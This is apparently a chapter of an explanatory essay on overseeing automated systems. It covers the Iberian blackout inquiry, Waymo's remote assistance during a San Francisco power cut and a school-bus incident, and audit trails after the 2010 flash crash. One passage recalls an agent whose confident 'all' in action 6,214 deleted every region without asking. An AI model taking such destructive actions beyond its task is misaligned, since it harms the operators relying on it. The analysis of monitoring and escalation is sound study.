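Under the official scale for classifying incidents, the high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a section of the panel's report, explains that the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, while a violation has to last longer than 30 seconds. An auditor who searched only for official voltage violations in Spain that day would have found none.

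### Who should have controlled the voltage

Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and that such equipment couldn't replace the continuous adjustment that power plants were supposed to provide. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the company insisted it "did not fail" when the final report appeared. The company also said the findings showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout.

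The panel's evidence partly supports the company. Several large conventional plants met their target for reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing it. But the panel also found substantial unused reactor capacity. Even if the reactors all worked when someone switched them on, relying on people to do so was too slow. The report avoids deciding whether Red Eléctrica or anyone else was liable.

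Among other changes, the panel recommends switching reactors automatically, having wind and solar farms respond to voltage, and applying the 420 kV limit in Spain. These recommendations are voluntary, although Red Eléctrica says many are already in place or under way. Automatic switching would have been fast enough for this event, but a controller with the wrong settings could connect or disconnect many reactors at once.

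The panel also wants grid companies to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator in normal operation. This lets them find relays with bad settings when the consequences are small, since a plant that disconnects too early on a quiet day does little damage but may also disconnect too early in an emergency.

### Piecing the record together afterwards

Investigators eventually reconstructed both blackouts in detail. In Ohio, the task force compared phone transcripts, computer logs and relay data with physical evidence. For the first line, the relay data showed the typical pattern of a short circuit through a tree and indicated where it had happened. At that spot, investigators found the remains of a tree with burn marks. The relay and the tree were independent sources, so their agreement was much stronger evidence than two matching entries in the same log would have been.

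The Spanish investigators had more trouble getting the execution record because many companies held parts of it. According to ESIG's presentation, significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies delayed the work. Some information was still missing when the factual report came out in October 2025, and the final report took almost 11 months. Rooftop solar systems were mostly invisible to grid operators, so the panel relied on data from two manufacturers to learn that many of these systems had disconnected.

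To speed up future investigations, the panel proposes permanent rules for sharing data, and drills in which companies practise delivering standardised records within 24 hours of a major event. It also wants grid operators and important power plants to have phones and data links that work for at least 24 hours without public networks. During the 2025 restoration, voice systems failed at some local network companies and generators but kept working at the main grid operators.

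Portugal's grid was fully restored by 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's by about 4 a.m. The blackout had also disrupted trains, phones and traffic lights. Traffic light failures can suddenly create work for people who oversee other automated systems, as a power cut in San Francisco did for the people who assist Waymo's driverless cars.

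## How about 70 people assist 3,000 Waymo vehicles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, Austin and other cities. A passenger gives the command by choosing a destination. The car's software then makes every steering and braking decision on the way, and nobody supervises the whole trip. When the software needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a question to a person in an office that may be thousands of miles away. Waymo calls this form of escalation *remote assistance*.

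The people who answer advise the car's software rather than drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software can use or reject their advice, and they don't continuously monitor any vehicle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. A grid operator, by contrast, sees more of the system and can act without waiting for a request from a power plant.

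As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Fewer vehicles are on the road at once, because some are parked, charging or under repair. Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If a car in service averages 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment. That would be about 23 per agent, with more at busy times and fewer at night.

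### How many machines one person can attend to

Robotics researchers have a formula for operator capacity, or how many machines one person can handle well. An early version appeared in 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the time a robot can work acceptably while its user ignores it. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the simpler version that researchers still use:

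operator capacity = time between needed interactions ÷ time per interaction

If a car needs help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 120 cars. Both papers call this number of machines per person "fan-out", but the fan-out of a command is the number of actions.

Olsen and Wood changed the measure because the old one, which timed how long simulated robots kept making progress when left alone, gave results that were too high. People in charge of the robots often stepped in earlier, because they saw a robot heading into a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Waymo's agents can't step in early, since they aren't watching when the car makes its mistake. Not watching lets each agent serve many more cars, but it also removes a chance to catch errors that the car hasn't detected.

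The time per interaction isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the instruction. Choosing and remembering both take longer as the number of robots grows, so the formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. Software can assign requests so that an agent doesn't have to choose, but the agent still has to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

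A high operator capacity also doesn't prove that the machines are good at their job. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could let people ignore a robot for longer just by slowing it down. Similarly, a robotaxi company could raise its operator capacity by making the cars ask fewer questions, whether or not the cars had become better at answering those questions themselves.

### Ten drones on paper, fewer in practice

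*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on drones that inspect buildings. In a simulated city centre, the drones flew themselves, but a pilot had to relaunch them after charging, redirect them and take over when one lost its GPS signal. A relaunch took about 5 seconds, a takeover 38 and a redirection 51. The average, weighted by how often each job came up, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, so the formula gave a capacity of 10.6 drones.

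Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each, using a headset that showed the fleet on a miniature model of the city. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots, for example, which drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
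| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload reported by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Each drone was almost as productive in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, but the pilots knew much less about the drones' condition. A manager who measured only output would conclude that one person could handle ten. Output per drone was lower with 15, which may be partly because there was too little work left, since the fleet covered about 480 of the 532 available points.

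With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and dealt with problems as they came up, much as Waymo's agents do. One licensed pilot said he would be comfortable flying five in the real world but would fly 15 only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because real drones have communication delays and more serious risks. They consider five to ten the practical range. Six pilots are too few to determine the limit more precisely.

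A capacity figure for drones doesn't carry over to cars because the jobs differ. But the comparison shows that a person can keep up with every request and still know little about what the rest of the fleet is doing.

### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help or how long a response takes, so the figures here are invented. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour, and each response takes a person 30 seconds. Each hour's 3,000 requests would then take 25 hours of work, so 25 people would be busy on average.

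A staff of 70 then looks like more than enough. If the cars request help independently of one another, the number of people busy at once averages 25, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy is nine standard deviations above that average, so chance alone would practically never keep all 70 busy at once.

But the cars share the same streets, so one event can lead many of them to send questions at once. If the number of questions triples to 9,000 an hour, answering them takes 75 people. The 70 on duty can answer only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour for as long as the surge lasts. After an hour, a car that sends a question waits more than four minutes for someone to read it.

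In practice, a waiting car sends no new questions, which slows the growth of the queue. At three questions per hour of driving, the queue would level off with about 200 cars stopped, because the other 2,800 would send as many questions as the agents could answer. At ten questions per hour of driving, it would level off with about 2,160 of the 3,000 cars stopped and waits of about 15 minutes, even though the agents would be answering questions just as fast.

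Slower answers have the same effect as more questions. If each question takes a minute instead of 30 seconds because the scene is confusing, 70 people can answer only 4,200 questions an hour. An emergency could easily cause both slower answers and more questions.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate them. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area.

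Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it can go, and waits until someone answers. The company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

The first traffic lights went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. The filing doesn't explain why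 the surge in requests came five hours after the first lights failed.

If each answer takes 30 seconds, which is an invented figure, 829 cars could keep all 70 people busy by each sending a question every six minutes. A car crossing a blacked-out city could reach several intersections with dead traffic lights in six minutes. Waymo hasn't said how many agents were on duty that day, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation with real figures.

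Most of the crossings went well. Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waiting for an answer is cautious for one car, but it became a hazard when many cars did it on the same streets. The solar plants in Spain that disconnected to protect themselves caused a similar problem for the grid.

### What 1,593 stops does and doesn't measure

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's cars had 1,593 of these in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it.

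Waymo warns against reading the total as the number of times its cars blocked a dark intersection. Traffic jams, erratic drivers and ordinary situations such as a crowded merge caused some of the stops. The company says only an expert's review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Some of the cars that staff retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic.

These are reasonable objections, but the count can also make the disruption look smaller than it was. A two-minute stop and a one-hour stop each count once, and the filing doesn't give the length of the stops, although the commission had asked for it. The 96% figure describes how the stops ended and doesn't measure how much traffic they held up before then.

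The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It probably counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area and one car could stop several times. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management said dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

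The hotline should have been a second way to get a human decision, one that people in the street could request. But Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline, so people who could see the blocked road had to wait too. Emergency lines need their own staff for the same reason that Facebook's engineers needed an emergency network that didn't fail along with the main one.

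### Cars that block one another

Adding staff might not have been enough. Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent tells a car it may go while another Waymo is stopped in front of it, the car still can't move and may have to request help again later. Clearing such a jam means answering the car at the front first, which requires software that treats the cars as a group.

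Smith also asks what the cars would do if a power cut took down the mobile network. No agent could then advise them, however many were on duty.

Smith also objects to how companies classify these cars. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, meaning the car does all the driving within a set area and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person being available to take over. The label matters less to an overseer than whether the car can pull over while it waits. If it can't, a slow answer delays the traffic behind it, including ambulances, as well as the passenger.

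### Asking less often

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. At the March hearing, the company said it had created a system for prioritizing problems and would keep a communication line open to the city during large events. It admitted it had not performed well, but in its January filing it had argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

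The alert would have been useful on 20 December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service. Marking a region replaces thousands of answers about single intersections with one decision about a district, so the human check happens earlier. But a wrong decision would reach every car in the region at once, so the marking needs the kind of safeguards that network companies have added for configuration changes.

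Waymo's planned growth gives it another reason to want fewer questions. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and that Waymo aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the invented rate of one 30-second question per car per hour, 20,000 cars would keep 167 people busy on average. For 25 people to be enough, each car could send no more than one question every 6 hours and 40 minutes.

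### A wrong answer about a school bus

Shorter queues don't help if the answer is wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

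The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody was hurt.

The escalation worked. The car stopped, and its software identified the right uncertainty and sent a clear question to a person. The person replied, but the answer was wrong. Without that answer, the car might have kept waiting legally. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the car initially behaved better than they did.

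Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it didn't in this case. This safeguard probably works best when the car has separate evidence that the advice is dangerous, such as a pedestrian directly in its path. It is much weaker when a person is supplying a fact the software couldn't determine confidently, because if the software could detect that "No" was wrong, it would have had little need for a person's answer.

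The mistaken "No" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept it waiting briefly. A company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car proceed near a possible school bus. That would double the work, but only for a small share of questions.

Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 3,000 cars each asked one question an hour all day and agents got one answer in 1,000 wrong, they would give 72 wrong answers a day. These rates are invented, like those in the queue example, and most wrong answers would probably cause nothing worse than a delay.

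### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how they use remote assistance. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to say how often people intervene.

Without this figure, which is half of the formula for operator capacity, regulators can't tell whether 70 agents leave a large reserve or barely keep up on an ordinary day. SFCTA says that Waymo's representatives also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although the company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

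Markey's report focuses more on where the agents work. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas, and they make up half of its remote assistance workforce. Overseas agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. Their median message delay is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States.

A missing US licence or a slow connection seems unlikely to explain the wrong answer in Austin, although the report suggests that either might. The agent was in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second should make little difference to a question about a stationary bus. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent answered "No".

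Delay could matter more for Tesla, which told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a delay limit for giving advice.

When it announced the report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill that would set standards for remote assistance and require companies to report on it. A count of interventions would be a good start but easy to misread. If cars requested help half as often, they might have become more capable or just less cautious. To tell which, a regulator would also need to know how often cars make mistakes when they don't request help.

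### Mistakes the car doesn't doubt

To see which errors remain when agents help, suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars meet 100,000 difficult situations and would handle 1,000 of them wrongly without help. The cars ask agents about 2,000 of the situations, including 900 of those 1,000. The agents answer correctly 95% of the time, and the cars follow every answer.

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Errors with no question | Errors left |
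|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Agents are right 99% of the time | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Cars ask twice as many questions, catching half of the missed errors | 4,000 | 200 | 50 | 250 |

Remote assistance removes 800 of the 1,000 errors in the first row, so it is well worth having. Better agents reduce the number further, but even perfect ones would leave the 100 errors that the cars made with high confidence. Sending agents more questions can increase errors, because the cars would have handled most of the extra situations correctly and the agents get some of them wrong. It also doubles the number of questions in the queue.

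The head of operations would face this limit if her agents asked for help only when they were unsure. The agent that entered "all" in action 6,214 gave no sign of doubt, so it would have deleted every region without asking. A rule such as "ask before deleting more than one region" is more reliable here because it depends on the action, not the agent's confidence. But an unusual event can make many systems meet the rule's conditions at once and send far more requests than usual, as happened with Waymo's confirmation checks in the power cut.

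To find confident errors, someone has to examine cases where the car asked nothing. In the first row of the table, 98,000 situations produced no question, and 100 of them went wrong. A reviewer would need to check about 2,900 of the 98,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Software could search for particular mistakes more efficiently, but only those somebody had thought to describe.

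Evidence from outside the company can fill part of this gap. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings of stopped school buses between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the passings on 12 and 14 January happened after it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

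The NTSB hasn't said how many of the cars in the other incidents requested remote assistance. If a car passed a school bus without requesting it, a remote agent would have had nothing to check. The Austin school district could still report that car, because the district doesn't rely on the cars' requests. The bus in the January case had cameras that film any vehicle passing its stop arms.

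## Reconstructing one sell order after the 2010 flash crash

The school-bus camera in Austin filmed passing cars whether or not they had sent a request for help. Financial exchanges similarly store every order they receive and every trade that results, so investigators can look up actions that nobody questioned at the time.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the flash crash. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces much of the fall to one sell order. It does not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) identifies it as Waddell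 & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

### An order with a volume target and no price

The fund wanted to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against a falling market, so it sold E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If the index fell, gains on the contracts would offset some of the losses on its shares. The order was for 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). That amount is a little over 5% of the portfolio.

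Large investors usually leave such a sale to an algorithm that splits it into many small trades. According to the CFTC, the investor picks settings from a drop-down menu, such as the sale's maximum length and share of market volume, then clicks "OK". This seller's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time and finished about twenty minutes later.

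Those figures fit the ones published by CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade. CME Group reported a volume of 5.7 million contracts that day, so 75,000 is 1.3% of the total. If trading had been evenly spread over the stock market's six and a half hours, 9% of the volume would have been about 1,300 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken 57 minutes. It took about a third of that because the market was much busier than average during the sale.

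The algorithm's own sales helped to increase trading volume. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They quickly resold the contracts, often to one another, and every resale counted as new volume. According to the CFTC and SEC, in one 14-second stretch just before the lowest point, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

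A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose all other traders together trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands a certain number of times within the minute, including the first sale.

| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in the first minute | Sold in the tenth minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,978 | 38 |
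| 4 | 1,800 | 2,812 | 27 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 6,188 | 14 |

In every row, the algorithm sells exactly 9% of the previous minute's volume. If the contracts it sells change hands more than 11 times each, it sells more than one further contract a minute later for each one sold, and the selling speeds up until the order runs out.

Rising volume is often a sign that a seller can sell more without moving the price. It was a poor sign on 6 May because traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, and few wanted to keep them.

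### Valid trades at absurd prices

The fall soon spread to shares. When futures are cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrage traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings the two prices together. As buyers withdrew, some orders to sell shares at any price were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that trading firms set so far from the market price that they expected nobody to accept them. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, recalls that some shares sold for $1 and others for more than $100,000.

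The exchanges' computers accepted these prices because they were valid entries, just as the database accepted "all" in action 6,214. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

At 2:45:28, an automatic check at CME Group's exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause and prices began to recover. Unlike Facebook's audit tool, which had to identify a bad command, this check only had to detect that the next trades would move the price too far.

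If the fund had audited the sale by comparing the trades with the order, it would have found no fault. The algorithm sold the right number of contracts and followed the volume rule. CME Group called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. But the fund surely didn't mean to sell into a collapse, since it was getting less for each contract and a falling market would hurt the far larger portfolio it still held.

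Within the previous year, the same fund had used a better method to sell as many contracts. It combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. According to the CFTC and SEC, the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

### Twenty-one weeks to explain half an hour

The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010, twelve days after the crash, and the final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The full reconstruction therefore took 21 weeks.

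The futures trading was easier to reconstruct because all E-Minis trade on one exchange, so a single record covered every order. Shares trade on many exchanges and through many brokers, each with its own records. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), investigators could send brokers electronic questionnaires known as "blue sheets", use the exchanges' own order books, or consult separate audit trails for some shares and for options.

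To join two of these sources, investigators had to translate them into one format and then find a detail that appeared in both, such as an order number. Some sources shared no such detail, and others shared one that wasn't specific enough, so one record could match several. Suppose a broker's file shows a sale of 500 shares at 2:45 p.m., and the exchange's file shows forty sales of that size in the same minute. Even if both files were correct and complete, the investigator couldn't tell which sale was the broker's.

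Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, says in *Statement On CAT Funding* that regulators had no readily available consolidated order data during the crash. The SEC proposed a rule to create such data three weeks after the crash.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail joins an order to its parts

That rule led to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each step of an order, from the customer's instruction through every change, transfer and cancellation to the final trades. The CAT's main purpose is to join these records, whereas the EU AI Act requires logs but does not specify how to combine them.

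Suppose a fund tells broker A to sell 10,000 shares. Broker A sells 6,000 on exchange X and passes 4,000 to broker B, which sells them on exchange Y.

| Who reports | Event | Labels in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the order for 10,000 | A1 |
| Broker A | Sends 6,000 to exchange X | A1, X7 |
| Exchange X | Sells 6,000 | X7 |
| Broker A | Sends 4,000 to broker B | A1, AB3 |
| Broker B | Receives 4,000 and sends them to exchange Y | AB3, Y2 |
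| Exchange Y | Sells 4,000 | Y2 |

Both sides of every transfer report the same label. The CAT matches the labels and gives the whole chain one identifier, the CAT-Order-ID. An investigator who starts from the sale on exchange Y can follow the chain back to the fund's order. If broker B mistyped AB3, the last two reports would look like a separate order with no customer behind it.

The links are weaker where a broker combines several customers' orders into one. Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that brokers have until 31 January 2028 to supply some of these links. The CAT also no longer stores customers' names and addresses. The SEC let the exchanges remove them over privacy concerns, so regulators still have to identify customers through sources such as the blue sheets.

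The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the CAT fully working in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. At one event a second, a person would need almost five million years to read the events from 2024.

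The CAT's operators reportedly counted 8.4 billion errors for trading on 13 January 2025, which would be about 1.4% of an average day's events in 2024. This is only a rough guide to data quality, because one faulty event can produce several errors and firms correct many of them later.

For anyone studying the flash crash, the CAT's larger gap is that it doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the order that the regulators blamed.

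### What the record costs and who will run it

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. For 154 trillion events, the 2026 budget works out to about one dollar per million events, so the expense comes from the number of events.

Some of the savings make the record less complete. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete CAT data older than three years and to produce the preliminary links between an order's parts only when a regulator asks for them. It also relaxed some processing deadlines. Deleting older data could matter most in a slow investigation, such as the one into the flash crash, where American authorities brought their case against a trader almost five years after the event.

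Who should pay for the database has been in dispute throughout. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan, which had split the cost between exchanges and brokers, but put its decision on hold. CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges run the database, assumed no income in its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) and projected that the $119 million reserve would run out around the end of September 2026. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding model that bases fees on the number of shares traded, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026).

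On 20 November 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to run the CAT itself. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would fund the system, and the SEC would recover the money through fees that investors would probably pay in the end. Instead of meeting the present limits on error rates, each firm would have to write its own procedures for correcting errors and review them every year.

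The proposal isn't law yet. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the current reporting duties continue for now. Some of the CAT's critics wanted to go further. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's chairman contributed, called for abolishing the database.

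### The same trades and several explanations

The dispute over the flash crash is mostly about the E-Mini market, where investigators had a complete record from the start. They broadly agreed on who had sold how much and when, but disagreed about why prices collapsed.

The day after the joint report's date, CME Group replied that the fund had made more than half of its sales while the market was rising again. By CME Group's count, the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the market fell most steeply. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures don't contradict the regulators' account. The 9% rule would produce a share below 5% when trading speeds up enough. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

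A share of total sales is also a poor measure of price pressure, because it counts every contract that high-frequency traders passed back and forth. The regulators looked instead at traders who were buying or selling to keep a position. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the sellers in this group sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while the buyers took only about 50,000. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 by then. Without those sales, the other sellers would have supplied about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the buyers took.

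This is the best argument that the order mattered. But the subtraction assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way without the fund, and no record can show that. Some other sellers may have sold because prices were falling, and some buyers may have bought only because the fund's selling had made the contracts cheap.

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the E-Mini audit trail, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the three previous days, with small holdings and a high volume. The difference that day was a large, brief imbalance between lasting sellers and lasting buyers, which other traders absorbed only at a much lower price. Because the high-frequency traders behaved normally, an auditor searching the record for unusual behaviour might have passed over them, even though their habit of quickly selling what they had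 bought could have made the fall worse.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the regulators' explanation that the fund's order caused the crash. Chilton blamed "no one culprit" and said the market was already short of buyers when the order arrived, after a day of bad economic news from Europe.

### The trader in the record

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. They alleged he had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This is called *spoofing*, and it makes other traders think many people want to sell. According to the CFTC, his orders at times made up a fifth or more of all sell orders in the E-Mini order book on 6 May. He switched the program off shortly before the steepest part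 of the fall.

His orders were already in the exchange's record. CME Group (2015) responded that it had thoroughly analysed all activity in its markets after the crash and had concluded, along with regulators, that the futures market didn't cause it. That is a generous reading of the joint report, which describes one of the day's two crises as a shortage of buyers in the E-Mini. The report didn't mention spoofing by Sarao, so investigators with access to the full record had either missed the pattern or not thought it important.

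Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea established his intent, which could only be inferred from the record because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. It is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash. The fund's order, his fake orders, the high-frequency traders and the bad news from Europe may all have been necessary, or prices may have collapsed even without one of them.

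Engineers can often answer such questions by experiment. Someone who doubts that "all" in action 6,214 deleted the other regions can run the action again on a copy of the database and get the same result. Nobody can run 6 May again without the fund's order. A simulation could replay the other recorded orders, but traders chose those orders in response to prices that the fund helped to set. Its designers would need to assume how the traders would have behaved without the fund's order, and people who disagree about the crash would disagree about that assumption too.

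The fund could improve its next order before that argument was settled. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, so a rule that halted the sale after a 2% drop would have stopped it partway through the fall. The drawback of such a rule is that a fund that sells futures as protection needs them most when prices keep falling. The fund could instead have had the algorithm pause and prompt a person to decide whether to continue, if someone was ready to answer within a minute or two.
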